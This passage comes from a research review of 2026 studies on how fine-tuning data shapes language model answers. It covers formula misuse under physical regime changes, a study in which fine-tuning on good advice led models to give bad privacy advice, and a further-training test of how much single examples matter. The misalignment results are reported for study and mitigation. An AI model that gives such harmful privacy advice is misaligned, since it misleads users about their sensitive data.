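None of these experiments varied the mechanism separately from everything else. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer. Its problems cover 72 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science, and each comes in two versions that differ by only one sentence but require different formulas. For example, the warming effect of a small rise in carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the increase, but calculating the effect of a doubling requires a logarithm.

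Models often applied the familiar formula to both versions. In 16 open-model configurations, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on the version where the formula fails, and 32% to 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value it gives.

The researchers then chose 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B could rarely solve and still had not learned after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. They randomly assigned each mechanism zero, one, two or four worked examples, fine-tuned the model briefly on those examples, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. They did this with two seeds, which gave 34 cases. Accuracy was 61 points higher with examples than without (95% interval 39 to 83). The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the 8 without.

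Without random assignment, mechanisms that are easier to learn might have received more examples. Six mechanisms received examples with one seed but not the other. For four of them, accuracy was close to 100% with examples and 0% without, and none of the six showed the reverse. This is strong evidence that the examples caused the gain, although most of the gain appeared only during the reinforcement learning that followed. A repeat with another model, Ministral 3 8B, had results in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

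Two further comparisons help identify what the model learned from. In one, the training data stated the correct physics formula in a sentence instead of showing how to use it in a worked program. This changed accuracy by only 6.5 points (interval −9 to 20). However, the models never repeated the sentence word for word when asked, so they may not have learned it.

In the other comparison, a frozen copy of the model was given a formula and guided the model being trained, token by token. On seven mechanisms that the model had never solved, accuracy rose from 0% to 71% when the copy was given the right formula. It stayed at 0% when the copy was given the formula for a different mechanism or no formula. The model trained on the same problems each time, so the difference came from the content of the guidance, not the wording of the problems.

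The main limitation is that the training and test problems came from the same templates, with different numbers, so training examples that shared a test problem's mechanism always shared its wording too. For one mechanism, the researchers could compare a template with an independently written problem. Both require subtracting the weight of a cloud's liquid water when calculating how strongly the cloud rises. Every model trained on this template solved the new test versions, but only 1 of 22 trained models solved the independently written problem, a benchmark question about a thunderstorm.

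Ran and colleagues rightly describe this as a single case, not a measurement of transfer. The mechanism involved also had no worked examples, and the original model could already solve it on some attempts. Still, the case shows that a model can be perfectly accurate on new numbers and fail on new wording. On 46 other benchmark problems, models trained with worked examples scored 19.0% and those trained without them scored 15.2%. That difference could be due to chance, and the problems did not necessarily involve the mechanisms that the examples taught. Adding a second, differently worded problem for each of the 17 mechanisms would make this study very close to the retraining experiment described above.

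### Rewording the test questions

Researchers can also reword the test questions and leave the training data unchanged. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of good advice that becomes bad advice in another setting. For instance, researchers should keep their data so that others can check their results, but a mobile app should not keep its users' sensitive data without good reason. Fine-tuning on advice like that given to the researchers raised the rate of bad answers to privacy questions from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%.

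The privacy questions were deliberately worded like the training questions. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had a language model reword them in three ways that kept their meaning. The first version used words as different as possible from the original. The second avoided 20 "booster tokens", the words in the questions that most increased the probability of words typical of the bad answers. The third changed the wording but kept the booster tokens.

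Rewording the training data lowered the rate of bad answers in all four models. Avoiding the booster tokens lowered it by about the same amount or slightly more, while keeping them generally brought the rate closer to its level with the original wording. Even without these tokens, the rate stayed well above its level before fine-tuning. Shared wording therefore contributed to the effect but didn't fully explain it.

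The remaining effect may not come from a shared mechanism. The reworded questions still ask for advice about what to do with data, and the model may simply have learned to recommend keeping it. This would be a generic prior, though a narrow one. Training on the study's other two subjects, the choice of farm animals by sex and descriptions of dangerous acts, raised the rate of bad privacy answers much less. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably help, but adding 50 examples of good privacy advice brought the rate back to its original level. The models could evidently learn to distinguish the two settings when trained on examples of the difference.

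Bakman and colleagues suggest that the questions from both settings have similar internal representations, so training changes them in similar ways. They tested this by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the model's activations during training, and in most cases the model then gave fewer bad answers. But it also learned the training examples less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so weaker learning may account for some of the improvement. The explanation also leaves open whether the representations are similar because of what the questions mean or how they are built. Rewording the training examples and repeating the fine-tuning would help separate these two causes.

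### Further training as a cheaper test

Anyone who has only the finished model can't repeat the original fine-tuning, but can still use the further-training test of Wei and colleagues. If $\theta^{+}$ stands for the parameters after further training on everything and $\theta^{+}_{-z}$ for those after further training without $z$, the effect on the query's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(z',\theta^{+}_{-z})-L(z',\theta^{+})\big]$$

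where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random data orders. The second term is necessary because further training usually changes the model even if nothing is missing.

Each run is short, but the number of runs grows with the number of examples and seeds. In their main experiments, the researchers tested 50 or 100 training examples per dataset with 100 seeds each, though 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the benefit of averaging. They removed single examples and left groups for later work. Groups would be more useful for distinguishing the effect of shared mechanisms from that of shared wording. With three short runs per seed, a researcher could train the finished model a little further on 200 mechanism matches, 200 wording matches and 200 random examples separately, then compare the margins on the drug questions.

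The result measures how sensitive the model is to an example, which is different from how much the example contributed to the model. In the case where ten mechanism matches raised the margin to 1.998, training on one more would raise it by only 0.001, even though such examples produced the whole gain. Conversely, the finished model may be very sensitive to an example that was never in its training data and so contributed nothing.

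If the base model is available, starting from it instead gives the examples more room to have an effect. A short run on the mechanism matches could then show whether they can turn the wrong answer into a right one. Whether they did so in the original fine-tuning would still depend on what the model had already learned from the other examples before it reached them.
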